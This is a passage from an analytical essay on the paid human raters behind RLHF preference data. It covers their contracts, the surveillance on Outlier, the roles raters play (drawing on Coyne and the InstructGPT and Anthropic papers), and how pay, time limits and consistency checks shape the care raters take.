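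Many of the designers thought that disclosing risks could reduce data quality. This is plausible, because a warning may put off people whose judgement the designer wants, and those who remain may be less sensitive to the material. But a worker who is shocked halfway through a task may stop reading carefully. The interviews recorded what designers believed about this trade-off but did not test whether it exists.

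These sources are good evidence that some of this work can cause serious harm and that warnings are haphazard, but they don't show how common the harm is. TIME spoke to four workers, the plaintiffs in the Scale suit chose to sue, and Qian and colleagues interviewed the people who set the tasks. The sources provide less evidence about people who rank ordinary answers, although Eastern Eye reports that contractors on Outlier described tasks with sensitive content.

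### What contracts leave out

Moderators may have little in writing about their work. The contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues studied were obtained through the European Union's data-protection law (GDPR), which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. The law can also protect people outside Europe if the company processing their data has a base in the EU. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has an office in the Netherlands.

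Five workers from Kenya and Nigeria asked for their files. Three had worked for Teleperformance and two for Sama. The process took from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance made its former workers use an online form that could not handle two kinds of request together, and in one case it sent a link that didn't work. Four of the five received a contract or an appointment letter. The Sama workers also received their non-disclosure agreements, which the company had not given them when it hired them. One copy was missing a page.

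Employment documents can conceal the nature of the job. Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "Swahili customer service representative" and told the worker beforehand that the job would involve only translation. One Sama job description asks workers to "resolve inquiries empathetically" but never mentions "content moderation" or warns about traumatic material. Workers who cannot prove what their job was may struggle to claim the health support that goes with it.

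Contracts could also be very short. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a year at a time, then for a single week, then for three months. Its non-disclosure agreements last for five years after a worker leaves and cover information about employees and the company's operations. The researchers argue that this stops workers from discussing their own hours and tasks, which they would need to do to form a union. Sama can also ask a court to order a worker to keep quiet.

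The sample is small, and all five had already spoken publicly about their conditions. Several members of the African Content Moderators Union co-wrote the paper, so they have a stake in the dispute. But the evidence consists of documents the companies supplied. The study shows what some moderators signed, but it can't show how common the terms are or whether people who rank answers sign similar ones.

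Sama has responded to outside pressure before. Tighanimine and colleagues describe its dealings with Fairwork, a project that scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama at first met none of Fairwork's thresholds. It then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 in 2023, but fell to 3 in the 2024/2025 assessment. It had also agreed to make one-year contracts the default, or to match contracts to the length of a project where possible.

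Vendors give a commercial reason for secrecy. Scale said in a statement quoted by Inc. that it had set up Remotasks as a separate platform "to protect customer confidentiality". A lab has a fair interest in hiding an unreleased model from its rivals, but that interest doesn't obviously extend to a rater's hours or pay, which a broad confidentiality agreement also covers.

Subcontracting makes the workers harder to trace and lets clients move the work elsewhere. In March 2023, a Kenyan judge temporarily blocked the dismissal of 260 Facebook moderators and barred Meta from giving their work to another contractor. According to Cook, Meta moved the work to West Africa while the workers continued their fight in Kenya. A year later, Remotasks withdrew from Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan.

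Research papers often leave these workers out as well. *The Ethical Ambiguity of AI Data Enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, FAccT 2023) compared papers from leading AI venues with psychology papers that also used crowdworkers. The psychology papers frequently reported ethics reviews, pay and the makeup of the group, but the AI papers did so far less often, even though the AI venues had similar guidance. The study covered crowdwork for AI research in general, including RLHF. When a paper doesn't report pay, nobody can test whether pay affected the labels, which makes it harder to learn from old datasets.

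### Surveillance on Outlier

Outlier, Scale AI's platform with more than 900,000 freelancers, collects a great deal of information about its raters. On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The tasks at issue include ranking answers and writing prompts, according to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*, so the case directly concerns people who supply preference labels.

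Reuters, which saw the complaints, describes up to 19 trackers that follow people as they work, including by recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds (*Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, The Straits Times, 2026). DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that it could reconstruct a video of a whole work session from the data. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*, noyb says that Outlier "forces workers to go through an invasive biometric verification to earn money". Workers have to upload an identity document and a video of their face repeatedly.

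Some of the trackers belong to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The group alleges that these companies receive workers' internet addresses and contact details, which they could use for advertising. Volny's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026), a Czech report, points out that sending the data to these companies does not prove that they used it for advertising.

Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent, and that it uses standard tools to check identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said it does not sell workers' personal data. Some projects use a separate tool to record time and screen activity, and contributors choose to switch it on.

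Fraud is a problem for rating platforms. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including an advert that shows what appears to be an Outlier dashboard. If someone other than the registered holder uses an account, the vendor's record of who gave a rating is wrong, and so is anything it infers from the holder's nationality or qualifications. Some identity checks are therefore reasonable. The complaints are that the checks are too invasive and are repeated without explanation.

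The screen recorder is optional, but that is a weaker defence because noyb's complaints concern different trackers. Volny found Outlier's terms for the recorder, published in August 2026. On selected projects it takes a screenshot about once a minute, and it can sometimes record video. The terms warn that the images may include private messages and other people's information. Consent is also a disputed basis for monitoring at work, since a rater who refuses may lose the job.

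Between December 2025 and May 2026, four workers asked what data Outlier held about them. According to the complaints, none received an answer. The regulators now have to decide whether Scale broke the law.

### Why workers organise, and why they stay

Workers have begun to organise, mostly in Kenya. The African Content Moderators Union helped run the study of contracts, and the workers who took part wrote tutorials so that others could request their own files. People who label data have also formed the Data Labelers' Association in Nairobi. Short contracts make organising harder for both groups, because an employer can easily get rid of an organiser by letting the contract run out, without dismissing anyone.

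Workers also have little say in the industry's discussions. Cook describes a 2024 meeting at which AI companies and outsourcing firms agreed that pay should improve. No workers were present when worker representation came up.

A Scale spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that contributors' feedback was "overwhelmingly positive" and that people value the flexible opportunities the company offers. The statement includes no figures, and people who depend on a platform for tasks have a reason to keep their feedback polite. But the claim is plausible for some contributors. The contractor on OpenAI's Project Lily who earned more than $50 an hour was well paid by most standards, and John thought working from home sounded pleasant before he discovered how little work there was.

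For others, the work matters because they have few alternatives. Rogelio, a former computer science teacher in Venezuela, turned to data labelling when he lost other work during the country's economic collapse and the pandemic. He earned just over $2 on his first day. His family earned $20 on their best day, but the task that paid it soon disappeared, and by early 2021 they could not earn the $5 a week that the platform Hive required before paying out. A woman whose health condition had kept her at home during the pandemic told Rest of World that she feared losing her data work because it was her only income. Workers in her position may value the job highly but be the least able to complain about it.

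## Whose judgement a rating is meant to express

A rater who cannot afford to lose the work has a reason to give whatever answer the client seems to want. This does the ratings no harm if the client wants raters to copy its own taste, but it can ruin them if the client wants to know what the public thinks. So whether a fact about raters affects alignment quality depends on what their ratings are for. Coyne (FAccT 2026) finds three purposes in RLHF research and argues that researchers rarely make clear which one they have in mind.

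### Extension, evidence and authority

Raters may extend the designers' judgement. Designers don't have time to assess every answer, so they hire raters to judge as they would. If the designers later disagree with a label, they can overrule it, because it was only meant to reproduce their view.

Raters may instead supply evidence about something the designers don't know. This can be a fact, such as whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine, or what a community believes, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Designers can't discard these labels just because they dislike them.

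Raters may also have some authority to decide, in which case their ratings count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a group that can settle a question on which reasonable people disagree. The developer then has a reason to train the model to follow the group's decision even if it thinks the group chose badly. Unlike a lone rater, a group can have this authority, but Coyne requires that it be a random or representative selection of the public and that the developer have agreed, at least implicitly, to let it decide.

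Each role calls for a different way of running the project.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge too much | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' answers, or raters with each other | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with each other | A single verdict is usually enough |
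| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers as the test | Keep the share of people who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers as the test | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

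Suppose 60 of 100 raters object to an answer. If they are extending the designers' judgement and the designers object too, the other 40 made a mistake. If the question is factual and the raters are independent and better than chance, the majority is very probably right. If the question is what the community thinks, the 60% is the finding, and it is lost if the label records only "objectionable". If the raters have authority, the 60 may win because voting is a fair way to decide, but a minority that loses every vote has grounds to complain.

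### InstructGPT's raters as stand-ins

Ouyang and colleagues name several groups whose preferences InstructGPT is aligned to. They first name the raters, who wrote the demonstrations and chose between answers. They then write that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of the researchers and, by proxy, OpenAI, because the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases. After that they name the customers whose prompts they used. Coyne treats the quoted sentence as a clear case of extension, but it is one item in a list, and the researchers do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

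The hiring rules fit extension better than the list does. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on each task. The researchers also scored candidates' replies to delicate prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, with a soft cut-off of 6. Finally, they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech, because the law did not let the researchers hire by demographic group.

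A cut-off on agreement can exclude careful raters as well as careless ones. Suppose that 30% of the test items depend on values, and that a careful rater who shares the researchers' values agrees with them 85% of the time. An equally careful rater with the opposite values agrees with them on only 15% of the items that depend on values and 85% of the rest, so scores 64% overall and fails. If only 10% of the items depend on values, the same rater scores 78% and passes. About 8% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinions and 1% for moral judgements, so a ranking test with a similar mix might have excluded few people for their values. The sensitive-speech test was more likely to exclude people for this reason, because it included political and judgemental text.

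Extension also requires raters to know what the designers think. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI gave the vendor written instructions and about 100 comparisons its researchers had made. This didn't work very well. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four answers, but with the raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. In OpenAI's later summarisation project, the researchers trained raters, gave them feedback and stayed in touch, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two answers.

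Chance gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. One way to correct for this is to subtract chance agreement from observed agreement, then divide by the most by which agreement could exceed chance. On this scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between researchers and raters rose from 0.17 or 0.28 to 0.54. Agreement among the researchers hardly changed, at 0.47 and 0.46. Closer contact is the obvious candidate for explaining the rise, but it may not explain all of it, because the tasks also differed.

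The researchers on the summarisation project often disagreed with each other, so a rater could match one of them perfectly and still contradict another. This complicates the idea that raters extend the designers' judgement, as well as Coyne's suggestion to treat designers' preferences as relatively homogeneous and disagreement between raters as noise.

Raters can also follow instructions that don't express everything the designers want. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers "really care about". A rater who followed the training instructions perfectly would have passed on the wrong priorities. The researchers did this knowingly, to postpone some difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

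### Anthropic's raters as a source of evidence

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly letting raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They started with US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. They assessed these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They banned a small number for very low-quality data but did not select anyone for agreement.

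Coyne reads these raters as having the evidence role, since the researchers chose people for their apparent judgement and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". The raters' low agreement with the researchers, 63%, is then not necessarily a fault, though it would be a poor result if the raters were meant to extend the researchers' judgement.

The ratings most plausibly showed what a small group of fluent, frequent users found helpful. They were weak evidence about facts, because raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, and the researchers had not expected much fact-checking. They were also weak evidence about public opinion. Even a random sample of 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on an evenly divided question, and these 20 were not a random sample. Bai and colleagues express a similar reservation when they say that reward scores predict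 people's preferences if the raters represent those people well.

### When a project mixes the roles

Some combinations of roles make sense. A jury's verdict can carry weight both because jurors are good at finding the truth and because the court picked them at random. Designers may also want raters to extend a preference that refers to other people, such as a wish to avoid whatever the public finds offensive. But raters can't have independent authority if the developer selects them for agreeing with it and corrects them when they don't. Coyne describes three kinds of failure that come from combining roles badly.

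**Self-defeat** occurs when parts of a project work against each other. For example, a developer might seek the community's view but remove raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds a minor case in InstructGPT, where the question about recognising sensitive speech for different groups drew on candidates' own knowledge, while the rest of the hiring process tested whether their judgements matched the researchers'. But his exception for preferences about other people may cover this case, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and knowledge of those groups would help. The conflict arises only if a candidate's knowledge leads to an answer that the researchers mark as wrong.

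He finds another minor case in Anthropic's Slack channel, which he says diluted the raters' judgement because researchers discussed hard cases there. Bai and colleagues say the channel served to ensure fair pay and let raters report problems. Raters used it to point out that one type of model was slow, and the researchers raised their pay. Such complaints do not dilute anyone's judgement, so the criticism holds only to the extent that researchers also used the channel to settle ratings.

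**Fragmentation** occurs when instructions don't specify whose standard raters should apply. One rater follows what seems to be company policy, another her own conscience and a third what he thinks most people believe, and the reward model learns from the mixture. Coyne suggests that this partly explains low agreement between raters, but he does not test it. His example is an InstructGPT instruction to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The example is weaker than it looks because the instruction comes from the guide for final evaluations, which defines all three words and explains how to trade them off. Still, the guide asks raters to follow the user's intention and then, in borderline cases, to pick the answer they would rather receive themselves, and these two standards can conflict.

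**Misattribution** occurs when a developer publicly misdescribes the raters' role. A company might claim that representatives of the public decided what its model may say, when its own staff chose the representatives and corrected their answers. This would seem to shift some of the blame for a harmful answer from the company to the raters. Ouyang and colleagues largely avoid this by saying whose preferences they used and how those people became involved.

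### Coyne's criteria for choosing a role

Coyne's first criterion is what kind of standard settles the question. If the answer is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, raters should supply evidence about the fact. If the answer depends on what a community believes or values, they should supply evidence about the community. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and neither kind of standard settles the question, the choice is between extension and authority.

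A company has an interest in how its own product sounds, which favours extension for matters of style. Extension also keeps responsibility with the company, while the other roles spread it more widely. But it gives a few designers power over decisions that affect many people, so Coyne favours authority for high-impact questions. One of his examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks the decision whether to answer calls for democratic input.

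Since a single answer can raise all these issues, Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate qualities and collecting each in its own way. People with medical knowledge could check the dose in an answer, a sample of the public could judge whether it is offensive, and the company could set its tone. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem when they collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, and that developers can use his three roles to decide who should set it. Developers would still have to make that decision, and the people they chose could disagree about the weights too.

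### Clients' categories at two annotation companies

Labour researchers describe a similar arrangement from the workers' side. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, report on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two image-labelling companies. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, almost all refugees and migrants from the Middle East, paid by the picture or label. The study draws on 24 interviews, including some with managers at other labelling companies and staff at a computer-vision firm in Berlin.

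On one project, workers in Sofia outlined damage to cars in photographs. When their outlines differed, a project manager called them in to practise together. The founder described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding". The manager did not know what the client would use the data for.

Another client in Sofia wanted workers to label faces by sex, age and ethnicity, and sent a list of seven ethnic groups. The researchers doubted that anyone could reliably assign these labels from a photograph. Their doubts surprised the manager, who said none of the workers had asked him about the task. The founder said that if a question did come up, the company would normally accept the client's interpretation.

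In Buenos Aires, a prospective client let a team invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. The workers argued over whether an SUV was a car and worried about what the client expected. A quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. One reviewer said she had been sure of her labels on an earlier project until the client rejected them, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. People at both companies similarly defined quality as doing what the client expects.

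Miceli and colleagues call this an imposition of meaning from above. Most workers didn't experience it that way, and many found clear instructions helpful, especially with tight deadlines. The researchers explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people come to see categories set by those in power as natural. The interviews can't easily confirm that explanation, because a worker who agrees with a label and a worker who has learned not to question it may both call it obvious. The researchers had also chosen companies with clear hierarchies, where they expected tensions over power. The study does establish that disagreements at these companies usually went up to a manager or the client rather than being discussed among the workers.

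### Rater bias or employer power

In their commentary *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) use such findings to criticise research on "worker bias", much of which treats raters' opinions as contamination to be removed. They object that this assumes a true label exists, that workers are free to depart from it and that workers' own judgement makes the data worse. In practice, a manager or client has already decided what counts as correct, and a crowdworker who ignores the instructions risks a ban. One worker, a retired woman in Venezuela, had a monthly pension worth one US dollar. Miceli and colleagues argue that people who depend this heavily on the work are less able to question instructions, and that researchers should treat workers' dissent as a possible sign of a flaw in the data.

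The argument corrects studies that blame workers for categories they did not choose, but rater bias and employer power can both affect the same label. The argument probably explains less about RLHF than about image labelling, because someone choosing the better of two poems has more room for personal taste than someone outlining a dent in a car door. Even InstructGPT's raters, who had been screened and given detailed instructions, often disagreed. Some of this was carelessness, but the instructions evidently did not settle every answer.

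Coyne's roles help show when imposing the client's categories is a fault. If raters are meant to extend the client's judgement, imposing those categories is the purpose of the job. In that case, the practice sessions in Sofia were good quality control, and the reviewer in Buenos Aires was right to accept the correction.

Even so, some of what the labour researchers criticise is bad for extension too. The petrol station team was trying to judge as the client would, but nobody had told it what the client wanted. InstructGPT's raters had a milder version of this problem, because they could not see where a customer would use an answer. Raters who are afraid to ask about an unclear instruction will also follow the client's wishes less well. So even a client that only wants its own view copied has a reason to explain the purpose of a task and make it safe to ask questions. OpenAI's chat room shows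 that a client can do this and still select raters strictly. In an anonymous survey, the 19 InstructGPT raters who replied generally thought their pay was fair and appreciated the contact with the researchers.

If the labels are meant to be independent evidence, imposition is a fault. Workers who assign one of seven ethnic labels by eye and send any doubts to the client tell it little that it has not already assumed. Calling the task "extension" would remove this objection but not the moral one. Coyne's argument from a company's interest in its own product is fairly convincing for a chatbot's tone, but much less so for a system that sorts strangers by ethnicity, because those strangers also have a stake in the categories.

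### Representation and the risk of dismissal

Authority is the role that fits least well with ordinary employment. Coyne says it makes little sense to treat raters as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing. He also considers the objection that raters who answer to a developer can't have authority over it, but replies that governments create independent agencies that can even supervise those governments. A developer could likewise choose the question and the rule for combining answers, and then not interfere.

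This shows that such an arrangement is possible in principle. Coyne does not discuss pay or contracts, but his framework has consequences for both. An agency is hardly independent if the government can sack its members over a decision it dislikes, and many raters have no protection against being dismissed in the same way. Outlier's terms, for example, let the platform close an account without notice. Even if a developer never uses such a power, it may still influence the ratings, because raters who think they could lose work over unusual answers will try to guess the expected ones. The team in Buenos Aires guessed the expected answers just to win a contract.

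Legislators and jurors are often paid too, so pay itself is not the obstacle. Pay becomes a problem when it depends on how they vote.

Evidence about public opinion requires less independence. People on insecure contracts can still form a good sample if they answer honestly and believe that nobody is grading their opinions. A developer can check whether they are answering carefully in other ways, such as including questions with plain factual answers or repeating a question to see whether the answers match. Anthropic's spot-checks of writing were closer to these checks than a cut-off on agreement is, although they favoured fluent writers.

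To give raters authority, a developer would need honest answers from a good sample, and it would also have to give up the power to remove people for their votes and to ignore a result it disliked. A developer that keeps those powers can still consult a panel of raters and learn from it, but it should not tell the public that the panel decided.

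## How pay, time limits and monitoring affect the care raters take

A developer needs its raters to read the answers before they choose, but nobody else can see how carefully they do it. A label looks the same whether the rater checked every claim or just clicked on the longer answer. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the developer or its vendor) pays an agent (the rater) for work whose quality depends on effort the principal cannot observe.

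Working conditions affect labels most directly through effort, since a rater who has too little time or is paid too little may read less. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models how a developer could check whether raters take care and pay them for doing so.

### Telling careful labels from coin flips

In the model, a rater treats a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On the careful ones, the rater picks answer y with probability p, the share of the population that prefers it. The share of labels in favour of y is then

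q = ηp + (1 − η)/2

This is the earlier formula for randomly flipped labels, with a flip rate of (1 − η)/2. Raters who are careful 80% of the time flip 10% of labels, so the developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels (1/η²) to compensate. If raters are careful half the time, the developer needs four times as many.

It is hard to tell from a single label how carefully a rater worked, because a rater who picks the less popular answer may just have a different preference. Testing the finished model doesn't help much either. The model learns from many raters' pooled labels, so a bad test result can't be traced to one person.

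The usual check is for an expert to label some of the same comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that the rater and the expert agree with probability

(1 + cη)/2

Here c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p′ − ½), where p′ is the probability that the expert picks y. It is 1 if everyone would pick the same answer and close to 0 if most comparisons are toss-ups. If p and p′ are both 73%, c is 0.21. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert 61% of the time, and one who flips a coin on every fifth item agrees 58% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other would take roughly 5,800 expert checks.

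Real comparisons are often clearer than that, but the problem remains. Liu and colleagues estimated that in three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater to bring errors down to a reasonable level. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred every week. The developer might as well pay experts to do the labelling, although their labels would need checking too.

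Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some comparisons twice and counting how often they give the same answer, a method they call self-consistency monitoring. The agreement formula is the same except that c becomes 1 − δ, where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats the same answer 95% of the time, and the rater who flips a coin on every fifth item repeats it 86% of the time. About 110 repeated comparisons are enough to tell the two raters apart.

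The method works this well because the model assumes that careless raters are random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so they would score better than a careful rater. Swapping the order of the answers would catch people who always click on the left, but not this rater. Repeated comparisons test reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) but not validity (whether it is correct), a distinction Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) draw in *Data Annotation as Measurement*.

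### Paying a bonus for care

Liu and colleagues then study a contract with a base wage and a bonus. The developer repeats n comparisons and pays the bonus if the rater is consistent on at least k of them. The rater knows the rule and chooses the η that best balances expected income against effort. The model assumes that raters dislike risk, that each further increase in care takes at least as much effort as the last, and that raters turn down the job if they would be better off without it.

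Suppose the developer repeats 100 comparisons, requires 90 consistent pairs and pays a bonus of $50. With δ at 0.1, a rater who is careful 80% of the time has a 16% chance of the bonus. At 90% care the chance is 65%, and at 100% it is 99%. Going from 80% to 90% raises the expected bonus by about $25, and going from 90% to 100% adds another $17. But a rater who goes from 50% to 60% gains almost nothing, because the chance of earning the bonus is still very low, so a threshold mostly motivates raters who are already close to it.

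The paper's main result compares this contract with an ideal in which the developer observes η directly and pays for the level it wants. Under the bonus contract, the developer's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(I·n·log n), where I measures how much each check reveals about the rater's care. If pay instead rises steadily with the share of consistent answers, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/(I·n), and no contract can improve on that rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size under the bonus contract and to 25% under the steady scheme. These rates alone don't show which contract is better at a given number of checks.

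Better monitoring makes either contract more effective. With the values of c used above and an ideal η of 0.9, one repeated comparison gives about as much information as 50 expert checks.

In the model, how much care raters take depends on whether their pay rewards it, and a flat wage doesn't, however high it is. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that higher pay alone produces better labels. In the ideal case, the developer pays just enough to compensate raters for their effort and match their alternatives, so raters with poor alternatives accept less. The model also assumes that an extra dollar matters more to people with less money. The developer can therefore get more care from these raters for less money, and would ask them for at least as much care as other raters.

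Real raters care about more than money and effort. In the model, anyone on a flat wage would label at random, yet the raters in OpenAI's summarisation project earned an hourly wage and agreed with the researchers far more often than chance. They may have found the work interesting, taken pride in it or worried about losing it. The model also fixes the number of labels, so raters can't take less care in order to label more items, and it gives each rater the same η on easy and hard items. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels often come from exhaustion or a lack of expertise, and bonuses can't fix a lack of expertise.

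### Experiments on pay and effort

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts had some 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk put traffic-camera images in chronological order, for nothing or for 1, 5 or 10 cents a set. Workers paid more per set sorted more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which Mason and Watts suggest is why the higher rate did not motivate them to take more care. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work at lower cost than paying for each word found.

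The first result agrees with Liu's model, in which the level of flat pay has no effect on care. But the experiment gave different rates to people who had already turned up, so it could not show whether better pay attracts better workers or keeps them longer. It also didn't test pay cuts, which many raters describe. According to Infobae, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and nearly all reported growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16. People who remember the old rate may respond differently to the lower one than people who never earned more.

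In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues tested bonuses for good work, also on Mechanical Turk. The bonuses improved proofreading but not handwriting recognition, and the researchers concluded that bonuses help only when more effort leads to better work. Rereading a page will turn up more typos, but staring at an illegible word may not make it readable. The bonus had to be large enough to notice, but the exact threshold for earning it mattered little. The threshold matters more in Liu's model, perhaps because its raters know exactly how close they are to it.

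In rating tasks that resemble proofreading, a rater who checks three more claims in a long answer may find another mistake. But a rater choosing between two jokes may know the answer after ten seconds, and a bonus is unlikely to improve that judgement. Harvey and colleagues trace bad labels to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. A bonus for care would mostly reduce errors, but it wouldn't clarify an ambiguous instruction.

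Ho and colleagues also found that workers treated ordinary pay as partly dependent on performance, because they believed a client could reject bad work. That belief was reasonable on Mechanical Turk, which gave clients 30 days to approve or reject a completed task. The best-known experiments on paying crowdworkers were run on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon has since closed. The platform's help page gives October 30, 2026 as the last day for awarding bonuses.

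### Time limits and bonuses on Outlier

Time limits give raters a reason to stop reading. According to Clubic, workers on Outlier get 20 minutes for a task at $20 an hour, and their pay is halved if they take longer. Clubic doesn't make clear whether the cut applies to the extra minutes or the whole task. Other accounts describe harsher or milder rules, which may reflect different projects or dates. The table compares these rules for a rater who needs 30 minutes to do a task properly.

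| Rule after 20 minutes | Pay for the 30-minute task | Hourly rate | What the 21st minute does to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pay for the extra minutes | $8.33 | $16.67 | Adds $0.17 |
| No pay for the extra minutes | $6.67 | $13.33 | Adds nothing |
| Half pay for the whole task | $5.00 | $10.00 | Takes away $3.17 |
| No pay for the task | $0 | $0 | Takes away $6.67 |

The British doctoral student who worked on Outlier said he earned a reduced rate for overtime, which suggests that only the extra minutes were paid less. But a former Scale employee alleges in a lawsuit, according to Gazetteer SF, that workers got nothing for time beyond a task's allotment. The contractor in Bianet's report, who worked through an unnamed talent broker, says tasks that ran over went unpaid. Scale says contributors know their rates in advance, but that doesn't establish how it pays for time over the limit.

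Whether half pay applies to the whole task or only to the extra minutes affects the labels. If the whole task drops to half pay, a rater who submits at 20 minutes earns $6.67, while one who takes another ten minutes to check the facts earns $5, which is $1.67 less for doing a better job. If only the extra minutes drop to half pay, the rater earns $1.67 for those ten minutes, which is worthwhile when no other task is waiting. If another task is available at full pay, the rater could earn $3.33 there in the same time.

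Tasks are not always available. Bianet's contractor says her project's workforce tripled, so new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her billed hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Workers competing for tasks have a reason to finish each one quickly so they are ready for the next, even without a penalty for being slow.

Bonuses can push in the same direction. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab, citing interviews with workers, told Reuters that Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to The Straits Times. Even a rater working all 24 hours would have only 7.2 minutes per task, so nobody could earn the bonus on tasks that take 20 minutes. The bonus works out to 50 cents to $1 per task, but a rater who completes only 199 gets none of it. Someone with ten tasks left and half an hour to go therefore has a strong reason to rush. Unlike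 the threshold in Liu's contract, which rewards consistent labels, this one rewards the number of tasks completed.

Fixed pay per task also rewards speed. The AI-training platform Mindrift says it pays the same for a task however long it takes. In its example, one trainer completes ten tasks in an hour and another completes three, so the first earns more than three times as much. Mindrift checks quality before it pays, so the effect on labels depends on how well the check detects careless work. If it catches only obviously bad work, trainers could still earn more by taking less care.

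Workers say that time limits affect accuracy. CWA, the American communications workers' union, surveyed data workers in the United States. Some of them get an estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had too little training. The union campaigns for these workers, and the survey recorded their opinions rather than their error rates, but they are well placed to know what they skip when they run out of time.

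By contrast, *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, by Lim, Larson and colleagues, found that accuracy fell only slightly when crowdworkers had less time to view an image before classifying it. The experiment limited viewing time partly to even out hourly earnings under flat pay per task. Combining several workers' answers still helped filter out complex images. But people can often recognise what is in a picture at a glance, whereas the Gemini rater with 15 minutes per task had to check facts, and finding out whether a quoted statistic exists takes longer.

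### Effort spent on satisfying checks

Strict quality checks can make people work harder without making their labels more accurate. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on nine months of fieldwork with AI trainers in China. Clients demanded very high accuracy on often ambiguous material. Workers did a great deal of hidden, excessive work to reconcile the two, and this "precision labor" harmed their health and finances. The researchers argue that the resulting accuracy is performative, because workers and managers have to construct it by settling ambiguities in ways that satisfy the client.

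Checking raters by their agreement with a reviewer creates a similar incentive. If pay depends on agreement, a rater who thinks answer A is better but expects the reviewer to choose B has a reason to choose B. This is fine when the rater's job is to extend the reviewer's judgement, but it makes the labels less reliable as evidence of what raters themselves think. Liu's model does not capture this effect because its careful raters always report their own preferences. Self-consistency checks avoid the problem because raters have no reviewer's choice to guess, but they reward following simple rules, such as choosing the longer answer.

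Raters find it harder to guess what a reviewer wants when the rules keep changing. On the project that Bianet describes, guidelines shifted and team leads rarely answered questions. Some wrote "No DMs!" on their profiles. Contractors worried openly that one badly rated task could end their job. They had a strong reason to try hard, but they probably spent much of that effort working out how their work would be graded.

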